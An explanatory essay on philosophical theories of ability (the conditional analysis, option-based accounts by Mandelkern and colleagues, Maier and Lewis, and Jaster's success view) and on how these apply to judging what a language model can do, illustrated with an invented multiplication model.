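# What counts as an AI system's option when ability is defined as success over options

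## Ability, and how a language model produces an answer

An ability is a power to do something, such as swim, speak French or multiply two large numbers. People now ascribe abilities to large language models as well as to one another. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Developers announce that a model can pass a bar exam, and governments want to know whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Philosophers have long asked what makes such claims true, usually of people. Some answer that an agent can do something if one of its options would bring that thing about, where its options are the things open to it to do at a given moment. The options of a person at a crossroads are easy to list, but it is much less clear what a language model's options are, and a model may count as capable on one list and incapable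 on another.

### Lucky success and ability

The word "can" can be read in more than one way. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), a paper on what "can" and "able" mean, describes a game of darts in which Jo needs a bullseye to win. Her young daughter Susie, who rarely hits the board, shouts that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. On one reading Susie is right, because nothing about her arm or the dart rules it out. But few people would agree that she is able to hit the bullseye, and that is what Jo would care about when deciding whether to let her throw.

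The gap is a problem for the standard treatment of "can" in linguistics, on which "S can do A" means roughly that S's doing A is compatible with certain facts about S and her surroundings. Susie's bullseye is compatible with all those facts, so her boast comes out plainly true. How rarely an agent does something is a poor guide to whether the agent is able to do it, so the natural repair of considering only what normally happens doesn't help. Any child who speaks English is able to say "The world is everything that is the case", though a small child who said it would be behaving at least as oddly as one who hit a bullseye.

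Suppose Susie throws a dart and hits the bullseye by pure luck. The philosopher Anthony Kenny would say she was not able to hit it, because he thought ability requires control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports his case of a hopeless player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and still lacks the ability. Mandelkern (2024) argues the opposite in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagreeing with his own earlier paper with Schultheis and Boylan. If Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, the natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit one at three o'clock is 0.1%. If ability required control, which she certainly lacks, the chance ought to be zero. This is a good argument about a single throw at a given time, but it leaves open whether Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Mandelkern expects no dispute that one lucky hit does not show that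 she can.

In *Ability and Possibility*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) argues that both camps are partly right, because "able" is ambiguous between a weak reading, on which accidental success is enough, and a stronger one. His later blog post *Ability, control, and chance* illustrates the difference with Cyril, who doesn't know the digits of pi. Cyril can recite the first ten digits in the weak sense, because he can say each of the words required ("three", "one", "four" and so on), but not in the stronger sense, because he doesn't know which words to say. Schwarz also applies the weak reading to a program that takes in any text and outputs a random string of symbols. His theory suggests that this program can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English, though he is unsure about this. Still, no one could rely on the program to translate. It and Jo's daughter both lack something close to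 what philosophers call agentive ability, the power of an agent to perform an action under its own control.

### Trying, and the person who cannot try

A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the specific ability to serve, meaning that she is in a position to do it here and now. If she is miles from any court without her racquet, she loses that specific ability but keeps the general ability she gained from years of training. Claims about language models, such as "this model can multiply", are mostly about general abilities. But every test is run in one particular set-up, so the general claim has to be inferred from the result.

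The best-known theory of ability goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. It goes by the name of the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

This gives the right result in both of Susie's cases. She would say the odd sentence if she tried, but nobody can be confident that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

People who cannot try are a problem for the conditional analysis. In 1968, Keith Lehrer imagined a man who is offered a bowl of small round red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so if he chose to take one, he would. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true. Mandelkern and colleagues are not wholly convinced that the conditional is true in this case, because the man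 has a phobia, but they grant it and add counterexamples of their own.

The analysis also fails in the opposite direction. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but most people would still say that she was able to make it. A defender can answer that the conditional describes only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that stroke while keeping the general ability. That may explain the golfer's case, but it doesn't explain the case of the man with the phobia, so some later accounts replace "would if it tried" with a condition on the agent's options.

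All these theories concern agents. Philosophers usually reserve the word "ability" for a power that relates an agent to an action, so a glass that would break when struck has a disposition but not an ability. Some of a person's powers are not abilities in this sense either. Speaking French is one, because it is an action, but understanding French typically is not. Whether a language model is an agent, or ever acts, is disputed. Harding and Sharadin stay neutral on this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the most detailed attempt to apply the philosophy of ability to such models. They point out that people say "able" of many things that are plainly not agents, such as a particle detector that is able to detect the Higgs boson or a warmer atmosphere that is able to hold more moisture. Their own theory is a conditional analysis in which "trying" requires very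 little. A model tries to add, in their sense, when the aim of adding best explains its output. It has the capability if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model can meet this standard for capability whether or not it has anything like the control that Susie lacks.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science, Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A small program called the tokenizer splits the incoming text into tokens and replaces each with a number. It may split the text in places a reader would not expect. Barolo says models for a long time could not count the letter r in "strawberry" because they did not receive the letters as separate items.

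Suppose someone types "What is 4,638 × 7,291?" This text is the prompt. The model takes the list of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a high score marking a likely continuation. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set. The software around it then turns the scores into probabilities by a standard formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

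Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a simplified example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three tokens. "Cat" scores 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Changing the temperature doesn't change the scores, but lowering it to 0.5 increases the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to about 0.50.

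The software next picks one token. It may draw at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. It adds the token to the end of the list and runs the model again on the longer list, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. The resulting text is the response. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

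This procedure matters for arithmetic. The answer to the question above is 33,815,658. If the model responds with only the number, the first token must contain the leading digits, which depend on carries from the rest of the sum. The model has to compute them in one pass through its weights. If it first writes out the partial products, each one joins the list, and the model can use it to produce later tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, describes such written steps as an external working memory.

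Most people use a model through additional software called a scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a scaffold as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. It adds that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and the scaffold together. To multiply two numbers with a calculator, the model writes text in an agreed format that contains the numbers. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Engineers often call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* draws a fine distinction between the two words, but it doesn't matter for this example.

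### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as the core function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each token in the vocabulary. The architecture and weights fix this function, while the tokenizer, sampling method, prompt format and scaffold are background conditions of a test. Harding and Sharadin compare this to testing Kevin, a man who claims to tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester must decide how bright the room is and whether Kevin may pick the vases up, but these are conditions of the test rather than parts of Kevin.

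Harding and Sharadin exclude these things from the model mostly for convenience. Researchers vary them from one test to the next, and a feature should count as part of the model only to the extent that every test holds it fixed. This rule excludes even the tokenizer, which stays the same throughout training, because some experiments have improved a model's results by splitting the text differently. When a scaffold becomes complex enough, chaining many calls together, Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to speak of a new model. Retraining, however brief, also produces a different model because it changes the weights.

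They call the choice "largely conventional", and one could draw the line elsewhere. Someone who buys a finished chatbot, with its sampling method and scaffold included, has little reason to treat those as separate from what she bought. But the tight boundary shows how much can change while the weights stay the same, which a looser one would hide. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives an example. The experimenters trained models on multiplication problems, only a fraction of which (a tenth or a quarter in some runs) came with the working written out. Under greedy decoding, the models stayed close to 0% correct throughout this first training. Under random sampling, accuracy in some runs jumped to roughly the fraction of problems with working. The two measurements differed only in how tokens were picked.

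### A model that multiplies

An invented model makes it easier to compare views of what a model's options are. Its task is to multiply any two four-digit numbers, and it counts as reliable if it gets at least 90% of the problems right. There are 81 million such problems, counting each order of the two numbers separately. For simplicity, the model has the same chance of answering each problem correctly, which is not true of any real model. That chance depends on the set-up, and all five figures are invented.

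| Set-up | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| A plain question | 2% |
| An instruction to work step by step | 60% |
| A prompt that contains the answer | 100% |
| A calculator | 98% |
| A plain question, after brief retraining | 95% |

With the tight boundary, the first four rows describe one model under different background conditions, and the last row describes a second model with new weights.

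A success rate of 2% is low, but luck like Susie's doesn't explain it. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and a blind guess among numbers of that length would be right about once in 99 million tries, so something in the weights already helps produce the right answer.

Real models show the same pattern, though not the same numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, while even frontier models can't do five-digit ones without writing out steps. Four-digit multiplications fall in between, and the experimenters used them for their test. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models without reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and improved only when they could use between 5,000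 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A calculator or a short program computes the result exactly, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* notes, but the model must still turn the question into the right instruction, which is why the invented figure is 98% rather than 100%. The models that had stayed near 0% under greedy decoding reached about 100% after a further round of training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards right answers.

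The 90% bar is arbitrary, as any bar would be, but every choice above 60% and up to 95% sorts the five set-ups in the same way.

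## Accounts that define ability through options

Lehrer's case of the man and the red sweets shows a gap in the conditional analysis. We need to know whether trying is open to someone before we ask what would happen if he tried. Several later definitions of ability take this into account. Three of them include a set of options, under various names. Their main rival doesn't use options and counts successes instead.

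### Trying something other than the deed

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the idea that ability depends on what would happen if the agent tried, but the agent may try something other than the deed in question. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

S can do A if and only if S's option set contains an action B such that S does A in the closest world where S tries to do B.

The "closest world" is the possible situation in which S tries to do B and everything else stays as much like reality as possible. The option set contains the actions practically available to S, which are roughly those S could reasonably decide on as a way of doing A or of not doing it. Which actions these are depends partly on the conversation in which someone says "can". When B is A itself, the formula gives much the same result as the old conditional analysis. It gives a different result when A is missing from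 the set, or when some other action would lead to A.

The man with the phobia is an example of a missing action. He could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so taking one is not in his set of options, and nothing else in the set would end with his taking one. He therefore can't take a sweet, even if he would take one if he tried.

In a milder case of the same kind, Ann invites John to dinner and he says he isn't able to come because he is going to a movie. Nothing would stop him if he tried to go to dinner, yet his reply sounds true. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that he has ruled dinner out, so the speakers leave it out of his set of options. If Ann answers that he can simply skip the movie, she makes dinner an option again, and now it seems true that he can come. This matches how people talk, but it is odd that John should gain an ability between one sentence and the next if an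 ability is supposed to be a fact about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about another family of theories that make ability depend on context.

The case of the golfer who misses an easy shot requires adding an action to the set of options. In this version, Jones, a skilled player, aims to the left of a tree and a freak gust carries the ball off course. He tried and missed, so on the conditional analysis he could not make the shot. But he would have made it if he had aimed to the right of the tree, which he knows how to do. If aiming to the right is included in his options, then he was able to make the shot. Milo, a weaker player, would probably have missed even if he had aimed to the right, so adding that option does not make him able to make the shot.

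If a basketball player misses because he is too tired to carry out the move he has chosen, Mandelkern and colleagues accept that he was not able to make that shot. If he misses because he lost concentration, they suggest that he tried only "to make the shot" and never tried the precise action required, such as throwing with a certain arc and spin. This explanation is a little convenient, because almost any failure can pass for a failure to try the right thing if the action is described finely enough. A good deal therefore depends on how finely one describes the options.

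David's breathing shows why B must sometimes differ from A. David is healthy and can breathe normally for the next five minutes. But if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would stop being normal, so the conditional analysis denies him an ability he plainly has. He can also keep working on a paper he is writing, and if he tried to do that, he would breathe normally without thinking about it.

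The same option set also defines compulsion. S cannot but do A if S does A whichever action in the set S tries. For example, John is in a lift whose two buttons are wired the wrong way round without his knowledge, so that "1" takes him to the basement and "B" takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to avoid the basement, he would press "1" and end up there. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press "B" and end up there. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he cannot avoid either floor, which is absurd. If his option set contains both button presses, he is not compelled to go to either floor, because each press takes him to a different one.

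### What a person can do in general

So far the formula covers only a particular occasion. For general abilities, Mandelkern and colleagues add a layer:

S can generally do A if and only if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, S's options at that moment include an action B such that S does A if S tries to do B.

Which situations are normal depends on A. For making ratatouille, they are situations with vegetables and a pan. The suitable proportion also varies, and half may be enough for a very hard basketball shot.

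The order of the layers also matters. "John can speak Greek" may mean that in normal situations he has some way of speaking it, because he knows the language. It may also mean that he has an option now, such as taking lessons, that would make him someone who normally speaks it. Similarly, the invented model is unreliable on plain questions but would be reliable after brief retraining, although the option of retraining it belongs to its engineers.

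It is also unclear which conditions count as "normal". A coach who asks whether a swimmer can manage two kilometres may mean in a cold, rough sea, and her listeners may know that. Two pianists may both be able to play a certain sonata from memory, one only in silence and the other only with a metronome ticking, so no single set of normal conditions lets both of them do it. A defender can plausibly reply that the context picks out different conditions for each pianist, but then "normal" means little more than "the sort of situation the speaker has in mind". People who test language models have the same difficulty. Nobody has settled whether the normal way to ask for a product includes an instruction to work step by step, and that instruction raises the invented model's success rate from 2% to 60%.

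Some things, such as a lift that can carry three thousand pounds, have abilities but can't try to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues propose that in such cases someone else does the trying. A normal operator has the option of loading the lift and pressing the button, and if she tries this, the lift carries the load. One could read many claims about software this way. "The model can multiply" would then mean that an ordinary user has some way of getting the product of two numbers from it, and the options would be the user's. The proposal doesn't cover a comet on course for a city, which is able to destroy the city whatever options anyone has.

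### Options as the starting point

Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, removes the trying and the conditional altogether. His definition of a general ability is:

S has the general ability to do A if and only if doing A is one of S's options in a large enough share of similar circumstances.

Here the option is the action itself, not another action that would lead to it. In *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, Cyr illustrates the consequences with two examples. Rachel speaks Mandarin, but novocaine is currently preventing her from speaking it. She lacks the option now but keeps the general ability, because she has the option in enough similar circumstances. Cyr, a poor basketball player, might have the option of sinking a free throw on some occasion, but he doesn't have it often enough to have the general ability.

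Maier leaves "option" undefined and identifies options by the part they play in choice. To describe someone's choice is to list several things open to her, among which she must decide. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, covers how to pick from such a list but has to start with one. Maier concludes that nobody can theorise about rational or moral choice without the notion of an option, and that it is always clear whether an agent has a given option. An agent also has far more options than she thinks about. Maier notes that at any moment he is in a position to write many sentences, only a few of which occur to him.

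Potentiality and skill can be defined in terms of general ability. An agent has the potentiality to do A if some series of actions, each an option for her, would give her the general ability to do A. For example, a course of lessons might give her the general ability to speak Mandarin. She has a skill if she has a general ability partly because of what she knows. *Options and Agency* (Maier 2022) also treats free will in terms of options.

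### Basic actions with nothing in the way

A third definition comes from a few pages of notes by David Lewis, one of the most influential philosophers of possibility. Lewis finished them in January 2001, the year of his death, and they appeared in print only in 2020. Lewis's *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”* takes its title from the Latin for "nothing stands in the way":

S is able to do A if and only if, for some basic action B, (1) doing B would be doing A, and (2) there is no obstacle to S's doing B.

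A basic action is one that a person performs without having to do anything else first, such as raising an arm. "Would be" can mean either that B causes the result A requires, as moving a finger turns on a light, or that B itself amounts to A, as saying certain words may amount to breaking a promise. An obstacle is something that would cause S not to do B, and would still do so if things were slightly different. In this formula, the option set consists of the basic actions that face no obstacle.

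The man's phobia is an obstacle in this sense because it would still hold him back if the bowl were a different colour or the day a little warmer. An ordinary preference usually isn't an obstacle. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, report that Lewis made an exception for preferences backed by overwhelming reasons, as when someone says "I can't, I'd go to jail". When the reasons for and against are closely balanced, the preference is not an obstacle and the person can act either way.

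*Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, a blog post on the outline, points out that Lewis wanted to explain only how people can be able to perform intentional actions that they don't perform, even if the past and the laws of nature settle everything they do. He was not interested in the ability to regrow injured skin, for example. In *Nihil Obstat*, a commentary published with the outline, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle likewise present Lewis's account as one on which ability is compatible with determinism.

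Kirschbaum (2025), in a later paper also titled *Nihil Obstat*, uses Lewis's idea to describe how people judge abilities. He argues that they rely on a rule of thumb: someone is able to perform a basic action if there is no obstacle, meaning that she might perform it. The range of possibilities that "might" covers depends on the kind of ability. This makes the account more flexible but leaves much for the speaker to settle. Lewis offered no theory of which actions are basic. That does little harm when the account is applied to people, since most readers will accept raising an arm as an example, but clause (1) can't be applied to a language model until someone says what the model's basic actions are.

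### Success without options

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, offers the main alternative. She calls it the success view:

S has the agentive ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

The formula contains no option set. Whether S has an ability depends largely on which situations count as relevant, and that depends on which facts about S one holds fixed. Someone with a broken arm lacks the ability to do a handstand if one holds the broken arm fixed, but may well have it if one considers only her muscles and training. Jaster also requires that S intend to do A in some of the relevant situations. The man never intends to take a sweet in these situations if one holds his phobia fixed, so he lacks the ability. He has it if one lets the phobia vary, which fits the thought that nothing is wrong with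 his hand.

This view can accommodate the golfer, because one miss in a gust of wind hardly changes the proportion. It also explains how ability can come in degrees, because a better golfer succeeds in a larger proportion of the situations in which she intends to.

Jaster considers how often S does A in the relevant situations where S intends to do A, rather than in all relevant situations, and supports this with an example from the philosopher Barbara Vetter. Two people are equally good at washing their hands, but one has a compulsion to wash them every five minutes. She washes her hands in far more possible situations than the other person does, but this doesn't make her better at it. Similarly, asking a language model to multiply more often doesn't make it better at multiplication.

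Jaster extends the view to abilities that don't involve action, such as smelling, digesting or reading a street sign without meaning to. In the wider version, any suitable trigger can take the place of the intention:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which a suitable trigger for doing A is present.

For smelling, the trigger might be an odour reaching the nose. David's normal breathing, which an intention would spoil, seems to belong here too. This version is also the easiest of all these definitions to apply to a language model, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model intends anything. A request for a product can serve as the trigger. (Harding and Sharadin's analysis of model abilities is a near relative, with a thin notion of trying in the place of the trigger.)

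But the result then depends on which situations are relevant. If they all contain a plain question, the invented model succeeds in 2% of them. If half also contain the instruction to work step by step, it succeeds in 31%. If the four set-ups that leave its weights alone occur equally often, it succeeds in 65%, which is still below the 90% bar. The success view roughly averages the model's success rates across situations, whereas an account based on options roughly takes the highest rate among its options, because one option that works is enough. If using a calculator is one of those options, the model's 98% success rate with it meets the 90% bar, however badly the model does with a plain question.

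Some of the newer accounts listed in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy share Jaster's stress on reliability. They respond to a puzzle from Anthony Kenny. Someone with an ordinary pack of cards can pick a card that is red or black, but she can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. If ability only required success in one suitable possible world, this would be impossible, because the card she picks in that world is either red or black, and she would therefore have the ability to pick a card of that colour. Sophie Kikkert (2022) and David Storrs-Fox (2023) therefore follow an older proposal by Mark Brown and use sets of worlds, so that the agent has to succeed reliably across a range of nearby worlds.

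Mandelkern and colleagues respond differently to Kenny's puzzle. They accept that on a particular occasion the person drawing a card either can pick a red card or can pick a black one, though there may be no fact about which. Their definition of a general ability avoids this result, because she may draw red in some normal situations and black in others.

### Jaster's objections to Maier

Jaster agrees with Maier that general abilities are a matter of proportions, but she doubts that the notion of an option is as clear as he believes. Decision theorists use more than one such notion. Some treat their theory as a model of how a mind chooses, in which case the mind has to work out its own options, and an observer can't identify them from the situation alone. Others want objective options, which are those actually open to the agent whether or not she has thought of them.

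Jaster quotes an unpublished definition of the objective kind by Wolfgang Schwarz, on which an act is an option if some change in the agent's intentions would bring it about. By this test, the man with the phobia has the option of taking a sweet, because he would take one if he intended to. He would also have this option in nearly all similar circumstances, so he would have the general ability by Maier's formula. Schwarz can accept this result because he doesn't claim that decision theory captures the everyday word "can", but Maier can't, because he wants to explain ability.

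Maier never defined options, in Schwarz's way or any other, so he can deny that the man has the option. But Maier pointed to decision theory to show that everyone already understands what options are. If decision theorists' usage doesn't settle the phobia case, pointing to it explains less than he hoped.

Jaster's next objection concerns determinism. A robot at a junction has two paths open to it in Schwarz's sense, even if its engineer can predict which way it will turn, because a change in its internal state would send it down the other path. Jaster thinks there is also an obvious sense in which such a robot, or a person in a deterministic world, could not do otherwise, and that Maier has no way to express it. But this objection depends on Schwarz's definition too. Cyr quotes a passage in which Maier explicitly leaves open whether an agent can have an option that the past and the laws of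 nature rule out.

Jaster also points out that people can smell things, though smelling is hardly an option that anyone chooses. Maier's account covers only actions, so smelling would need a separate theory, whereas the two versions of her own account follow one pattern. She allows that a philosopher may limit an account to actions, but she wants a principled way to get from one kind of ability to the other. How much this matters for a language model depends on whether its answers are more like actions or more like smelling.

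### Whether the accounts assume what they explain

Kearl and Wallace raise a more basic objection to the theories of Lewis and of Mandelkern and colleagues. They argue that both take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, which is what a theory of ability most needs to explain. For Mandelkern and colleagues, Jones is able to make the shot because he has the option of aiming to the right, and he has that option only if he is able to try to aim to the right. Lewis explains what people can do in terms of the basic actions that nothing prevents them from performing.

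They argue for this with a variant of Lehrer's case. Mari has a phobia of red sweets, but her therapist has misled her into believing that she has none. If her options depend on what she knows, then taking a red sweet is one of them, because it is a reasonable thing for her to decide to do, and the formula wrongly implies that she can take one. If her options depend on all the facts, including the phobia, the formula gives the right result, but only because the description already includes the facts that determine what she can try to do.

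Kearl and Wallace also take examples from Vetter's work of people who act without trying to do anything, such as a running back who sees a gap in the defence and runs through it, or an improviser who picks up a partner's suggestion. One could object that these people do try but don't notice it. Kearl and Wallace answer that trying would then require so little that it would accompany every action and couldn't explain any of them.

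If trying to do something is just acting with that aim, then asking what S can try to do is almost the same as asking what S can do. The rule for what goes into the option set then either gets cases like Mari's wrong or already includes part of a theory of ability. The rest of the formula is still needed, because even a complete list of the movements open to Jones doesn't establish whether he can reach the green. That also depends on what would happen if he made them.

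Mandelkern and colleagues replied to the worry about circularity that they aimed at "elucidation, not reductive analysis". Kearl and Wallace accept this as a defence of a theory of what "can" means, but not of a theory of what ability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the account as incomplete. The account doesn't explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man.

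The gap is often harmless when the definition is applied to people, because almost everyone agrees on what a healthy adult can try to do. No such agreement exists for language models, so two people can accept the same definition of ability and still disagree about whether a model can multiply, because one counts single tokens as its options and the other counts prompts.

Kearl and Wallace recommend accepting some power of agents as basic and studying it directly. They mention Maier's options and Vetter's potentialities as two ways to do this, and they think Lewis's account could also be developed this way. Vetter's potentialities are powers, such as a glass's potential to break, that she takes to be more fundamental than facts about possible worlds. The philosopher Helen Steward starts from what she calls two-way powers, which an agent can exercise or not exercise even with everything up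 to that moment held fixed. She thinks only agents have such powers.

Jaster's position is somewhat better. In 1973 Donald Davidson warned that the "if" part of a definition of ability must not contain a verb of action, or any verb that invites the question "can someone do it?". "Try" breaks this rule. "Intend" is less of a problem because forming an intention may not be an action, but one can still ask whether the man with the phobia can intend to take a sweet. Jaster needs only to ask whether he intends to in some relevant possible situation, which is a question about possibility rather than ability. Her answer still depends on whether one holds the phobia fixed, and whoever applies the formula has to make that choice.

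## What makes something an option

Defining ability in terms of options requires a rule for what counts as an option. Philosophers have looked for one by studying simple cases in which the obvious list of options leads to the wrong conclusion about what an agent can do.

### A hundred buttons

Lizzie stands in front of buttons numbered 1 to 100. One of them wins a prize, but she doesn't know which, and she may press only one. Mandelkern and colleagues, who take the case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, think that on the most natural reading it is not clearly true that Lizzie is able to win. They illustrate this with a second case, in which she is on a plane that is falling fast. One button on the console turns on the autopilot, and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says that she can. If they then learned that she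 had no idea which button to press, they would be right to blame her for saying so.

Yet Lizzie can press any button she likes. Suppose the seventh is the winner. On Mandelkern and colleagues' definition, she can win if she has an option such that she would win if she tried it. Pressing the seventh button looks like such an option, so the definition seems to imply that she can win.

To avoid this result, they restrict what counts as an option. An action is normally an option, relative to a goal, only if the agent knows that it is a way of reaching the goal or a way of not reaching it. They allow that true belief might be enough. Lizzie knows neither about pressing the seventh button, so pressing it is not an option relative to the goal of winning. The unspecific action of winning the prize is an option, because she knows that winning it is a way to win it. If she tried to do that, she would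 press some button or other, but nothing determines which one. So on their account, "Lizzie can win" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

If someone asks whether Lizzie can press the seventh button, the goal is to press that button rather than to win. She knows that pressing it achieves this goal, so it is now one of her options, and the answer is yes. Her options therefore change with the question, which explains why people accept that she can press each button but hesitate to say that she can win.

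Because the seventh button wins, pressing it is the same as winning. It also follows, oddly, that whenever "Lizzie can win" is not true, "Lizzie can press the seventh button" is not true either, as long as the option set stays the same. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that nobody ever notices this, because merely considering the second sentence makes pressing the button an option again. They support the reply with an exchange in which Matt says that Lizzie can't win. Sally answers that Lizzie can press the first button, and the second, and so on, and that one of these is the winning button, so she can press the winning button and win. It would be reasonable for Matt to take back what he said. According to the theory, this is because Sally has changed which actions count as options by going through the buttons one by one.

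### What Lizzie knows and what an onlooker knows

An onlooker who knows which button wins can truly say that Lizzie can win, because she just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two readings of "can". On the subjective reading, which they take to be the usual one, an agent's options depend on what she knows about her situation. On the objective reading, they depend on all the relevant facts, whether or not she knows them. Lizzie knows that if the seventh button is the winner, pressing it is a way to win. The onlooker adds the fact that it is the winner, and relative to that fact, pressing it is one of her options.

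The objective reading differs from the weak sense of "can" in which even Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, can hit the bullseye. To show this, Mandelkern and colleagues give Susie an expert opponent called Smith. Neither player knows that the darts are slightly heavier than usual. It sounds true that Smith is able to hit a bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight. It doesn't sound true of Susie, although either of them could happen to hit one. Smith could make the right throw if he knew about the darts, but no information would enable Susie to make it.

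This is a good reason to separate what an agent can do from what she knows about it, but the option set doesn't have to change with the question. We can say that all hundred presses are open to Lizzie whether or not anyone mentions the prize, and that she lacks only the knowledge of which one wins. The verdicts stay much the same. A theory of rational choice needs all hundred options anyway, because Lizzie has to press one of the buttons. If the prize is £100 and she has no clue where it is, each press is worth £1 to her, and she has no reason to prefer the seventh.

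### Red cards and exact points

If "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this rule holds even in the weakest of the standard logics of possibility. Ability doesn't follow the rule in Kenny's example of a card player, who can pick a card that is red or black but can't pick either colour on request. Kenny concluded that ability is not any kind of possibility.

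If the cards lie face down, the player is in much the same position as Lizzie. He can take the fifth card from the left, which happens to be red. A friend who has seen the faces could truly say that the player can pick a red card by taking the fifth. The player can move his hand where he wants and lacks only the information about which card is red.

A dart player's problem is different. In *Options and Agency*, Maier points out that someone may have the option of hitting the board without having the option of hitting any particular point on it, although the dart must land on some exact point. Telling her which point wins a prize would not help, because she can't aim that finely. Maier's explanation is that our options are more coarse-grained than the world, since we control it only up to a certain level of detail. Though he leaves options undefined, he thinks that two principles hold of them.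 Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, a review of the book, state them roughly as follows:

- The Possibility Principle: if doing A is an option for S, then it is possible that S does A.
- The Performance Principle: if S did A, then doing A was an option for S.

The converse of the Possibility Principle is false. It is possible for the dart to land on an exact point, but hitting that point is not an option.

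Kikkert and Vetter object that the Performance Principle doesn't fit this explanation. Suppose the player throws and the dart lands on a particular point. By the principle, hitting that point was an option for her all along. But under this explanation it was not an option before the throw, because she had no control over which point she would hit and it was never reasonable for her to deliberate about hitting that one.

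Mandelkern and colleagues hold something similar to the Performance Principle. They say that, after the fact, whatever the agent did will nearly always count as having been available. This is consistent with their view because they take the option set to depend on the conversation, and a conversation after the throw is a different one. Maier can't easily say the same if options are the real alternatives an agent decides between. He could instead limit the principle to descriptions under which the agent could have chosen what she did. Hitting the board would then count as an option, but hitting the exact point she hit would not. The limited principle fits better with his idea that options are what people deliberate about, though it is less simple than he wanted.

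Describing options too coarsely also causes trouble. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) discusses a professor who has been invited to write an article. The best outcome would be for her to accept and write it, but she expects that if she accepts, she will put it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining. If her options are accepting and declining, she ought to decline. If they are accepting and writing, accepting and not writing, and declining, then the first is the best, so she ought to accept. She can't do both, and the two cases differ only in how finely her options are described.

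### Options as decisions

Hedden thinks such conflicts disappear once the right kind of thing counts as an option. He requires that an agent be able to do whatever is an option for her, that she believe she can do it, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

He argues for the second condition with a hiker called Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She is in fact able to ford it, but she has serious doubts. Decision theory ranks an action A by its expected utility:

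EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here P(O | A) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome O if she does A, U(O) is how good that outcome would be for her, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting across is worth 10 to Jane, being swept away −100 and turning back 0, and that she thinks an attempt has a 70% chance of success. Fording the creek includes getting across, so if she fords it, she has zero probability of being swept away. Fording therefore scores 10, which is better than turning back. But deciding to ford it scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23, which is worse than turning back. Jane would be foolish to step into the water on the basis of fording's score of 10, so fording should not be on her list of options.

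The third condition comes from comparing Jane with Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires but could not get across. If what a person ought to do depended on whether she could in fact cross, what Jane ought to do would differ from what her twin ought to do, and neither could know which of them she was.

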